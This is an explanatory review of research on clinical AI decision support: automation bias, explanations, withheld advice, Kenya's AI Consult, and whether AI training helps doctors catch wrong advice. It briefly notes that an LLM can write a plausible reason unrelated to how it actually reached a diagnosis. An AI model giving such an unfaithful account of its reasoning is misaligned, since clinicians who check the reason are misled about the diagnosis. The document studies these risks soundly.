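Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over ordinary references. In the earlier trial of 50 doctors, which used the same cases and an ordinary version of GPT-4, access to the AI raised scores by only about two points. GPT-4 working alone did about equally well in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain the difference. But 32% of the doctors in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so practice with chatbots may account for some of the gain.

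### Showing the reasons

The system also gave reasons for its diagnoses, which helped one doctor catch a mistake she could not have found from the diagnoses alone. The AI had counted fever among a patient's signs, but the case gave a temperature of 99.6°F, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines a fever as 100.4°F or more. The doctor objected and the AI withdrew the claim.

Studies disagree on whether explanations usually help clinicians catch an AI's errors. In a 2024 study of chest X-rays, local explanations, which point to the part of the image behind the advice, raised doctors' trust in the AI whether or not it was right. But two studies from 2026 found that explanations helped readers correct the AI's errors, either as stated reasoning or as heatmaps, which colour the areas of an image that most influenced the AI.

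These results conflict less than they seem to, because trusting a tool and correcting its errors are different outcomes. An explanation can make a doctor more willing to follow advice in general and still expose some of the worst advice. Whether it does more good than harm depends on which errors the tool makes. Suppose an AI tool misreads 20 X-rays, and doctors who see no explanation catch half the errors. The tool's explanation is a mark on the image. When it marks a patch of plainly normal lung, doctors catch three-quarters of the errors. When it marks an ambiguous shadow, which looks convincing, they catch only a quarter. If 12 of the marks are on normal lung and eight are on ambiguous shadows, doctors with explanations catch 11 errors instead of 10. If those numbers are reversed, they catch nine. Two research teams could therefore test the same explanations on different sets of errors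 and reach opposite conclusions.

The kind of explanation also matters. A heatmap shows where the software found its evidence but not why that evidence suggests pneumonia. A written reason gives the doctor a claim to check against the patient's record, as with the fever. However, an LLM can write a plausible reason that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so a doctor who finds no fault with the reason has not checked the diagnosis.

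### Withholding doubtful advice

Some designers would rather hide AI advice that is likely to mislead. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this approach with 259 clinicians from hospitals in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. The cases involved patients with acute respiratory failure, which is commonly caused by pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each cause needs a different treatment, and a patient may have more than one of these causes or none. The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100.

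Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Some saw all the AI's scores. For the others, the tool replaced wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only conditions where the researchers had marked the AI's score as potentially harmful, nearly always because it was wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Wrong advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
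| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. For every 100 conditions that needed treatment, clinicians missed 11 more when the tool deferred to them than when they had no tool. They may have taken the lack of advice as a sign that the patient didn't have the disease, much as a clinician might be reassured when Epic's sepsis score raises no alert. Yet before starting those cases, they had confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues point out that missing a needed treatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

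The overall improvement from 50% to 55% is less certain, because the researchers compared each version of the tool with no AI, not with the other version. They could also withhold every wrong score and very few right ones because they knew the correct diagnoses, which no hospital would know when using the tool. A real tool can withhold only its low-confidence advice, so its high-confidence errors would still reach the clinician.

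### A tool that reviews the clinician's decisions

AI Consult, a tool developed by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, has an AI check the clinician's work, whereas in the designs above a doctor judges the AI's advice. The clinician examines the patient and types her notes as usual, and an LLM (GPT-4o) checks them in the background. It shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate problem and a red alert for a serious one. She has to acknowledge a red alert before going on, but the decision remains hers.

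Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who study for three years and then do a one-year internship. In WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer named Vyonne Njeri describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold. The software displayed a yellow box with advice to check his heart because it was beating too fast, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The alert prompted Njeri to listen, but she needed her training to recognise the sound.

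Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. Penda had randomly chosen half the clinicians in each clinic to have an AI decision-support tool. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool graded a sample of the notes, and found that those with it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits. The grades were a rough measure, since two physicians who graded the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which makes the tool's underlying model, GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

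The clinicians also began to make fewer mistakes before the tool alerted them. The share of visits in which the software's initial check raised a red alert fell from 45% at the start to 35% by the end for clinicians with the tool. For their colleagues, whose alerts the software recorded but didn't display, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians were learning from the alerts. Some may have learned to write notes that avoided alerts, since clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. But red alerts about treatment also fell, and longer notes wouldn't correct a wrong prescription.

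In the tool's first month, clinicians who had it left problems unresolved almost as often as those without it. Penda then appointed experienced users in each clinic to coach their colleagues, and told clinicians how their record on red alerts compared with everyone else's. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% in the comparison group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been due to chance, to 13%. Penda's engineers had also made the tool faster, which may explain some of the improvement.

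An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during that first month. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. At that stage red alerts didn't always appear clearly on the screen, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them. If she hadn't, a course on AI would not have helped her act on them.

The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. Patients' reports were less encouraging than the physicians' grades. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

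### Whether patients did better

The main outcome of a later trial, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, was patients' health. ReachMD reports that researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They followed 9,691 patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't clear up. Failures occurred in 2.2% of visits with the tool and 2.0% of visits without it, which is not a significant difference.

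The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* stresses that clinicians' work improved. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged that clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. According to epocrates, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate.

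Better decisions may have had no measurable effect on patients' health because most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, 14 times as many as this one had. WEMU also reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. This decrease is hard to reconcile with the raw failure rates, which were slightly higher with the tool, and neither figure is evidence that patients benefited. At four cents per patient, though, the tool would be worth buying even if it prevented only a few failures.

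### Testing a tool where people will use it

Much of what Penda learned about its tool could only have come from its own clinics. Its developers first considered checking each visit when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. But by then the clinician had often explained the plan and felt awkward about changing it, so the developers moved the check to when the clinician finished typing each part of the record. Early versions raised red alerts when a patient's history lacked details, even ones that Penda's clinicians didn't normally record. The team relaxed that rule but kept the red alert for missing vital signs. Staff who watched colleagues at work found that the tool had become too slow for them to use its advice in time, which nobody had noticed in testing. A clinic with different habits would need different changes.

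Penda also ran the software in shadow mode, where it checks current patients and records its alerts without showing them to anyone. A hospital can use shadow mode to count how many alerts a new tool would raise on each ward, and how many would be right, before the tool influences any decisions. In Kenya, shadow mode also showed how many problems clinicians left unresolved when they didn't see the alerts, and therefore how much difference the alerts made.

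Even a good local test can miss rare harms. Before developing the current version of its tool, Penda's staff reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases from an earlier version and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could assess. When a harm doesn't occur in n cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, which here is 3%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so the review couldn't rule out harmful advice in as many as 12,000 of them. The review was enough to justify a careful trial with continued monitoring, which Penda ran. Staff reported 12 safety incidents during the study, and reviewers found no harm caused by the tool's advice, although in three incidents the tool failed to suggest a safer course.

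Few hospitals work like this. Penda had invested for years in digital records and a quality programme, and it developed AI Consult together with the supplier of its record system. Its leaders could see the result of every check the software made. A hospital that buys its tools from a supplier may be unable to change when an alert appears or what triggers it. Many hospitals don't monitor most of their models, though they could. Relying on the workplace instead of on training would require hospitals to do a good deal of work that they now neglect.

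### What clinicians need to know about the design

Those who favour education reply that a warning helps only people who understand it. The orange light in Qazi and colleagues' trial covered everything from ChatGPT's usual accuracy to just short of complete confidence, so a doctor who took it to mean "probably fine" could be badly misled. A green result can also mislead clinicians who treat it as proof that they are right. At Penda, physicians found a diagnostic error in 21% of visits in which the tool's last check of the diagnosis was green, compared with 46% of those in which it was red.

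Many of the clinicians in these studies had also received some training. Qazi and colleagues accepted only physicians who had completed at least 10 hours of instruction on LLMs, including practice in evaluating their output, which is more than twice what the University of Saskatchewan recently added for its first-year students. Everett and colleagues showed their doctors how to use the system and reminded them that it could be wrong. Penda's coaches explained the tool's strengths and limitations. These studies show what better design adds for clinicians with some preparation, so they can't show that better design makes preparation unnecessary. To find out, researchers would have to test trained and untrained doctors, each with and without the traffic light. If the light helped untrained doctors as much as trained ones, a hospital could reasonably spend its money on the software first.

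The study of withheld advice hints that preparation matters. Among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher when the AI deferred to them than when they worked alone. Among those who hadn't, it was 13 points higher. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that formal training might reduce the problem. But the clinicians who had used a tool before were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers didn't test whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

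Advocates of better design can accept most of this reply and keep most of their case. Explaining what a green tick means takes a few minutes, and the hospital that installs the tool is the best place to do it, because an update may change the meaning. Penda's coaches taught clinicians when to type their notes and which alerts they had been ignoring, without needing to teach them about neural networks. The 10 hours of training in Qazi and colleagues' trial are harder to dismiss, because they covered LLMs in general and nobody knows whether the traffic light would have worked without that training.

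## Does AI training help clinicians catch wrong advice?

Before Qazi and colleagues added traffic-light signals to ChatGPT's advice, their group at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS) in Pakistan tested how doctors with AI training handle bad advice without an on-screen warning. The doctors did markedly worse when the advice contained errors. This earlier trial is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI training protects patients from a tool's mistakes, but its results are easy to misinterpret.

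### Twenty hours of teaching and three planted errors

The 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases. They could use their ordinary references and, if they wished, read a ChatGPT-4o recommendation for each case.

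The researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations shown to 22 randomly chosen physicians. The other 22 saw ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. Three physicians then marked the answers without knowing who had seen the errors. The marking plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) rewarded reasoning, as in the traffic-light trial, but gave the final diagnosis no more than two marks, so a doctor could get the diagnosis wrong and still earn most of the marks.

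Physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 in the preprint. That interval may be too narrow. The 44 doctors gave at most 264 answers, and the reported margin of about six points either way is close to what you would get by treating each answer as if it came from a different doctor. But a doctor who accepts one planted error is probably more likely to accept the next, so 264 answers from 44 doctors carry less information than the same number from 264 doctors. Even a somewhat wider interval would leave little doubt that the errors lowered scores.

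The averages understate that harm, because half the cases in the second group contained no planted error. Physicians given sound advice named the right top diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the second group was right in only about 62% of the flawed ones, since 62 and 90.5 average about 76. On that assumption, the errors caused missed diagnoses in nearly three of every 10 flawed cases. NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The errors couldn't mislead doctors who never opened the advice, so the rate among those who did was presumably higher, perhaps four in 10.

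However, every physician in the trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. If untrained doctors would have missed the diagnosis in half of the flawed cases, the course prevented about two-fifths of those mistakes, but if they would have missed it as often as the trained doctors did, the course prevented none. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) accurately cites the trial as evidence that training "did not eliminate automation bias", but a hurried reader could take this to mean that training didn't reduce the bias either.

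The trial suggests that a course alone will not make supervision safe, since doctors still accepted a good deal of bad advice after 20 hours of training. But they were given ready-made ChatGPT recommendations, so their lessons on writing prompts were no help. A 20-hour course devoted entirely to finding errors might have done better.

The trial also had no group without AI, so some of the 14-point gap between doctors who had flawed advice and doctors who had good advice may be help that the first group didn't get rather than damage from the errors. A hospital deciding whether to buy a tool therefore can't tell from this trial whether its doctors would do worse with an unreliable tool than with none.

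The Lahore study lacked an untrained group, and a comparison with doctors from another study cannot reliably show whether its course made a difference. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered cases unaided and with an LLM. When their unaided answer was right and the LLM's was wrong, they resisted the wrong advice 64.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.0 to 78.4). The estimate for the Lahore doctors is similar, at 62%, but it includes doctors who never looked at the advice and cases that they would have got wrong anyway. The doctors, cases and errors also differed between the studies, and any of these differences could hide a large effect of training or create a false one.

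### What trained doctors gained from AI

The Lahore group's other trial points to the opposite problem, in which doctors make too little use of good advice. For *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which LUMS reports has appeared in Nature Health, the researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to work with or without ChatGPT-4o. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), required at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output. Both groups could use ordinary references and had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes.

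Among the 58 doctors who finished, those with ChatGPT scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent about 10 minutes on each case. But ChatGPT alone scored about 83%, 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it.

The trained doctors therefore missed some good advice. A course that made them more suspicious could easily have lowered their scores. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about how well the doctors would have resisted them.

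Training may not account for all of the 25.5-point difference between this result and that of a trial of 50 US doctors. The trained doctors gained 27.5 points from an LLM, while the US doctors gained two, which was not a clear gain. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), which reports the US trial, gave half the doctors access to GPT-4 and did not require any training.

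| | Lahore trial | US trial |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 58 | 50 |
| LLM training required | At least 10 hours | None |
| LLM | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Dates | December 2024 to May 2025 | November to December 2023 |
| Time for up to six cases | 75 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Score without the LLM | 42.6% | 74% |
| Score with the LLM | 71.4% | 76% |
| Adjusted gain (95% confidence interval) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
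| LLM alone | About 83% | 92% |

(The scores for the US trial are medians and those for Lahore are means, with the last Lahore figure worked out from the 11.5-point gap.)

The most obvious difference is how much room the doctors had to improve. US doctors without the LLM scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher after adjustment. The Lahore doctors started so low that ChatGPT could have added 39 points. Dividing each gain by the possible gain gives a fairer comparison. The Lahore doctors achieved about 70% of their possible gain and the US doctors about 12%, or at most half if their true gain was at the top of the confidence interval.

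The room for improvement doesn't explain everything, and training may account for some of the rest. But a doctor who does badly alone also has good reason to accept ChatGPT's suggestions. One who copied every answer would capture 100% of the possible gain without any training, but would also accept every planted error. The large gain in Lahore may partly reflect a readiness to follow advice, which led doctors in the other trial to accept errors. The model was also newer, the doctors had more time, and chatbots had become more familiar by 2025.

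Both trials compare doctors who had an LLM with doctors who didn't. In Lahore, even the doctors without ChatGPT had taken the course. To isolate the effect of training, a single trial would have to compare trained and untrained doctors working on the same cases with the same model.

Goh and colleagues examined whether familiarity with LLMs made a difference in their trial. Doctors who used LLMs more than once a month gained five points from access to GPT-4 (interval −7 to 16), while the others gained nothing (−8 to 7). This difference would be expected if practice helped, but the intervals are far too wide to establish that it did. The team suggests that hospitals could train clinicians to write better prompts, or build good prompts into the software so that clinicians wouldn't need that training.

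A much larger study has a similar problem. Qunaibi, Al-Qaaneh and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence*, tested 326 general practitioners and internists from 39 countries before and after a 90-minute online course. The average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the pass rate rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But the doctors took the first test unaided and could use GPT-4 in the second, so GPT-4 alone might have produced the whole improvement.

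After the course, the doctors also had more confidence in AI's accuracy, even though the course had taught them to evaluate AI outputs carefully. They may have been right to trust GPT-4 more, since it had probably improved their scores. Because the researchers planted no errors, the study can't show whether the doctors had become easier to mislead.

### The same mistake from a colleague

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. If they are right, the errors planted in the Lahore trial might have misled doctors as much in a referral letter from another hospital. The trial had no group that saw the same errors under a colleague's name, so it can't show that the doctors trusted ChatGPT more than they would have trusted a person. It measured over-reliance, which can happen without automation bias.

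In *Do as AI say*, a 2021 experiment, researchers showed chest X-rays with diagnostic advice to radiologists and to doctors in internal and emergency medicine. They attributed the advice to either an AI system or a fellow radiologist, and made some of it wrong. In *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, they report that all groups of doctors were susceptible to the wrong advice, whichever source it was attributed to. The internal and emergency doctors, who had less expertise in reading X-rays, were more easily misled.

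The experiment used only eight X-rays, and the doctors judged them on a website, knowing that no patient would be harmed. The sample also leaned towards less experienced physicians, who may rely more on advice. Still, changing only the label is the right way to test the objection, and the result supports it.

Labelling advice as AI or human does affect what doctors think of it. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice more highly when they believed it came from an AI rather than a human radiologist. They were also most accurate when the advice was attributed to an AI and included marks on the image. But all the advice was correct, so the study doesn't show whether physicians' higher opinion of AI would have made wrong advice more dangerous.

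If doctors accept wrong advice from any source, part of the remedy has little to do with AI. Students who learn to look for findings that don't fit a diagnosis before accepting it can apply that habit to a senior doctor's opinion, a referral letter or a chatbot's answer. Medical schools already try to teach this, so supporters of universal teaching can't credit AI lessons with all of the habit's benefits.

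AI tools may still deserve some lessons of their own. A colleague's mistake usually reaches one patient at a time, whereas a tool can give the same wrong advice to every doctor in a hospital. The researchers behind the X-ray experiment point out that doctors usually consult a colleague after looking at the case themselves and then discuss it. Advice that simply appears on a screen allows no discussion, and they suspect that it encourages doctors to look for evidence that confirms it. (A doctor can now argue with a chatbot, but most risk scores and image readers still can't reply.)

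### Lectures, warnings and surveys

Teaching in medical schools is usually much shorter than the Lahore course. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave second-year students a lecture on what AI can and can't do, followed by a patient case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate, 26 became less accurate and 94 stayed the same.

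Two and a half times as many students improved as got worse, which is good evidence that the chatbot helped with this case. It doesn't show whether the lecture helped, because all the students heard it. Hayden and colleagues found that the weakest students improved most, but students with poor first answers had the most room to improve, and some would probably have done better on a second attempt anyway.

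Students who changed their answers rated the AI more influential than those who didn't, whether the change was for better or worse. Hayden and colleagues take this as a sign that students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. That is plausible, but the ratings are weak evidence for it, since a student who changed her answer on the AI's advice was right to call it influential even if the advice was wrong. To find out whether students could tell good advice from bad, a teacher would have to ask them how likely each suggestion was to be correct.

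Warnings are easier to provide than lectures, and many chatbots already display them. In a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues, standard disclaimers that ChatGPT can be wrong made no significant difference to medical students' diagnostic decisions, according to a brief description in *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* (Almeshari, Asiri and colleagues, 2026). One reason may be that the students already knew this. In Almeshari and colleagues' own survey of 435 healthcare students in Saudi Arabia, 75% acknowledged that LLMs can give inaccurate information, although only 18% had attended any formal training on them.

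Warnings did work in three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). The participants, who were not doctors, pretended to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue. If most of the cells were dark, for example, the patient had the disease. An AI gave advice on the first 60 pictures and repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants then classified another 25 pictures alone, to test whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

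In their first experiment, Vicente and Matute told one group of university students that the AI was wrong 20% of the time and another that it was right 80% of the time. The two statements mean the same thing, but students who heard about the errors followed less of the wrong advice and picked up less of its bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can make mistakes also reduced the bias that people picked up. In the third, people who worked without any AI made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning.

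The difference in tasks may explain why these results differ from the medical students'. Anyone who looked carefully at the pictures could see whether the dark cells outnumbered the light ones, so a warning only had to make people look. A medical student with a difficult case may take a disclaimer seriously, reread the chatbot's answer and still find nothing wrong with it. The wording could matter too. "Wrong in one case out of five" gives a doctor more reason to check than "may contain errors" does, and a hospital that had tested its tool could easily put such a figure on the screen.

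The remaining evidence comes from surveys, which mostly find that people with more AI literacy report better habits. Wei and Wang (2026), in *Association between generative AI dependence and medical students’ clinical reasoning*, surveyed medical students three times. Students who depended more on AI reported less critical thinking, but this link was weaker among those with high AI literacy. In the usual reading of the figures, an increase of one standard deviation in dependence was associated with a fall in critical thinking of 0.38 standard deviations for students with average AI literacy, and about 0.21 for students one standard deviation above average.

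Supporters of AI teaching would predict that pattern, but it would also appear if conscientious students rated themselves highly on every questionnaire. Wei and Wang point out that their measure of clinical reasoning is based on how students describe their own thinking and doesn't show how accurate they are with real patients. Another survey, by Xin and colleagues, followed 372 senior students through a year of clinical rotations. According to the editorial *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, it too relied on self-reported critical thinking.

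*Medical students' AI literacy and attitudes towards AI* found that students at two German medical schools who had taken AI courses of up to 30 hours scored higher on AI literacy. Students with a strong interest in AI also scored higher, and they are the most likely to choose a course. Even if the courses did raise the scores, a student can do well on an AI literacy test and still accept a wrong diagnosis. The Lahore doctors had 20 hours of AI literacy teaching.

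### A trial that would settle it

No trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive AI training or not and then shown them wrong advice. Such a trial would not be especially difficult to run. Researchers could recruit doctors who had never taken an AI course, train a random half of them, and give everyone the same cases with a mix of right and wrong advice. Each case should come with right advice for some doctors and wrong advice for others, so that an unusually hard case couldn't distort the results. The two groups should also have similar clinical experience, because experience gave some protection against wrong advice in the mammogram experiment that Sánchez reviews.

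Qunaibi and colleagues decided against an untrained group because the course was doctors' main reason for taking part. A waiting list would solve this problem, since the untrained half could take the course after the test. But a curriculum committee would learn more if the comparison group had the same number of hours of ordinary clinical teaching. Opponents of AI lessons say those hours would be more useful elsewhere, and a comparison with doctors on a waiting list couldn't test that claim.

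The number of doctors depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose that untrained doctors catch 50% of wrong advice and that training would be worth having if it raised this to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a rise at the usual 5% significance level, the number of judgements of wrong advice in each group is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 167.

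If each doctor judged only one piece of wrong advice, each group would need 167 doctors. If each judges three, the groups can be smaller, but they still need more than a third of 167 doctors, because one doctor's judgements tend to be alike. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the 167 judgements by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgements per doctor and ρ measures how alike one doctor's judgements are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With m = 3 and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1.4, so each group needs 167 × 1.4 ≈ 234 judgements. That requires 78 doctors per group, or 156 in total.

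A ρ of 0.2 is slightly cautious. Goh and colleagues assumed between 0.05 and 0.15 when they planned the US trial. Those values would reduce the number needed to between 62 and 73 doctors per group. But if 30% of doctors ignored the advice, as in Lahore, it would be harder to detect any effect of training on how doctors judged the advice. The researchers could avoid this by showing everyone the advice.

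A trial of 156 doctors would be more than three times the size of the Lahore trial, but quite feasible. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 247 physicians took part in about seven weeks. The researchers also left the AI advice out of one randomly chosen case for nearly every doctor. Doing the same in the training trial would provide the unaided results that the Lahore trial lacked. Doctors are harder to recruit for a 20-hour course than for six online questions, but the Lahore group has done it.

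The share of wrong advice is harder to choose. If three of six recommendations are wrong, doctors may notice after two or three cases and start to doubt all of them. With three wrong out of 12, doctors are less likely to become suspicious, though 75% accuracy is still lower than a hospital should accept. At the Lahore pace of 10 minutes a case, 12 cases would take two hours.

The trial must count how often doctors reject good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice. In the earlier invented example of 100 patients, the doctor was right at first and the tool was wrong in 10 cases, while the tool was right and the doctor was wrong at first in 20. The table shows three possible results of training for these patients.

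| Invented result | Wrong advice resisted | Right advice adopted | Final answers right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained doctors | 50% | 80% | 81 |
| Trained doctors who judge the advice better | 65% | 80% | 82.5 |
| Trained doctors who are slightly too wary | 65% | 72.5% | 81 |
| Trained doctors who are much too wary | 65% | 60% | 78.5 |

A researcher who tests only wrong advice would find all three courses equally successful, even though the second would not change the number of right answers and the third would reduce it. By the same formula, detecting a fall in the share of correct advice adopted from 80% to 72.5% takes about 500 judgements in each group before any correction for clustering, three times as many as detecting a rise in errors caught from 50% to 65%. The trial of 156 doctors could therefore show that training helps doctors resist errors and still miss a loss that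 cancels the benefit.

Both percentages depend on the doctor's first answer, which also means the trial needs more doctors. If doctors are right on their own in about 70% of cases, as the 46 physicians in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* were, three pieces of wrong advice give only about two chances to see whether a doctor abandons a right answer. The trial would then need nearly 100 doctors in each group. But knowing the first answer would let the researchers distinguish a doctor who dropped a correct diagnosis from one who had never thought of it.

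They would also have to decide what to teach. When the LLM's advice carried a supporting citation, the same 46 physicians adopted 77% of the correct suggestions that contradicted their own wrong answers, compared with 34% without one. But citations also lowered their resistance to wrong advice from 92% to 35%. A course could teach students not to trust advice just because it has a citation, by having them open references that are real but don't justify the diagnosis. This would take an hour or two instead of 20 hours. If students caught as many errors after the short course as after the long one, schools would have much less reason to argue about the timetable.

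Doctors in both groups should then take a second test some months later, with an LLM that didn't come up in the course. A hospital will replace its tools several times before a newly trained doctor retires, and she can't take 20 hours of lessons for each one.

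## Which catches errors, medical knowledge or knowledge of AI?

A doctor's medical knowledge stays useful each time her hospital replaces its AI tools. If doctors also catch the tools' errors mainly through medical knowledge, a school that moves an hour of teaching from medicine to AI could make its graduates worse supervisors.

To catch a wrong suggestion, a doctor has to examine it closely and then recognise the mistake. If she examines half of the wrong suggestions and recognises 80% of the mistakes in those, she catches 40% (0.5 × 0.8). If AI lessons lead her to examine 60% instead, she catches 48%. But if the school cut so much medicine to make room for those lessons that she recognises only 65% of the mistakes, she catches 39%, slightly fewer than without the lessons. A different doctor might examine 90% of wrong suggestions but recognise only 40% of the mistakes. More medical knowledge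 would help her much more than a reminder to look.

### Ten answers from GPT-3.5

Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, asked final-year students at Imperial College London to judge ten answers that GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, gave to five-option questions from past final exams. Five of the ten answers were wrong. Across the ten questions, a median of 61% of students judged correctly whether the answer was right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The figure fell to 56% when the researchers excluded students who gave vague or inaccurate reasons.

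Waldock and colleagues describe no AI training for the students, although some later papers cite the 56% as a result achieved after such training. The exercise was part of a revision lecture in January 2024, and only 5% of students knew what "clinical prompt engineering" (writing good clinical instructions for an LLM) meant.

The students mostly credited their medical teaching. Of their comments on which official teaching had helped most, 72% named the pathology module or interactive case-based sessions. When they gave an accurate reason for a judgement, they cited a specific pathology test 62% of the time, a blood marker 24% and a symptom 14%.

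This result gives some support for putting medicine first, but the exercise could hardly have produced a different one. To judge whether an exam answer is right, a student has to know the medicine, and knowing how developers trained GPT-3.5 won't tell her what causes blood in the urine. Knowledge of AI is more useful on a ward, where an LLM might cite a guideline that doesn't exist or fail to account for a drug allergy that nobody typed in. A student who knew to expect such failures could look for them.

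The students were also better at spotting wrong answers than at accepting right ones. On average, 71% of those who responded recognised a wrong answer as wrong, but only 57% recognised a right answer as right, so they would have rejected more than two-fifths of the good advice. Being asked whether GPT-3.5 was correct probably made them suspicious. (The share of students who responded fell from 98% to 59% during the exercise, and if the least certain gave up first, the later results are flattering.)

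Waldock and colleagues conclude that students need to know a subject before they can appraise an LLM's answers about it. They tested the students about eight weeks before final exams and think the students might have done better after finishing their revision.

### How much experience protects

If medical knowledge protects doctors from wrong advice, experienced doctors should resist it better than beginners. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an experiment in which Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with help from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40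 were wrong.

When the tool's suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category almost 80% of the time, and radiologists averaging more than 15 years of experience did so 82% of the time. Testing only on these cases would have shown little difference between the groups. When the suggestion was wrong, the inexperienced group chose correctly less than 20% of the time and the very experienced group 45.5%, so experience helped but didn't reliably prevent errors. Dratsch's suggested remedies include showing users how confident the system is and teaching them how it reasons, so he doesn't treat the result as a reason to teach only medicine.

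Comparing cases with right and wrong AI suggestions can exaggerate the harm from wrong suggestions if those cases are also harder. Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, allowed for this by testing everyone without AI first. They showed 259 Swedish doctors and medical students 21 photographs of eardrums, for 30 seconds each, and asked them to classify each ear as normal, acutely infected or having fluid behind the eardrum. The participants then saw the same images with AI advice that one of the researchers had made up. The advice was right for 18 images and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%.

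| Participants | 18 images with right advice: before and after | 3 images with wrong advice: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 69% → 83% | 35% → 17% |
| Doctors, up to 5 years' experience | 64% → 81% | 40% → 24% |
| Doctors, 6 to 10 years | 67% → 83% | 42% → 27% |
| Doctors, 11 years or more | 71% → 87% | 56% → 36% |

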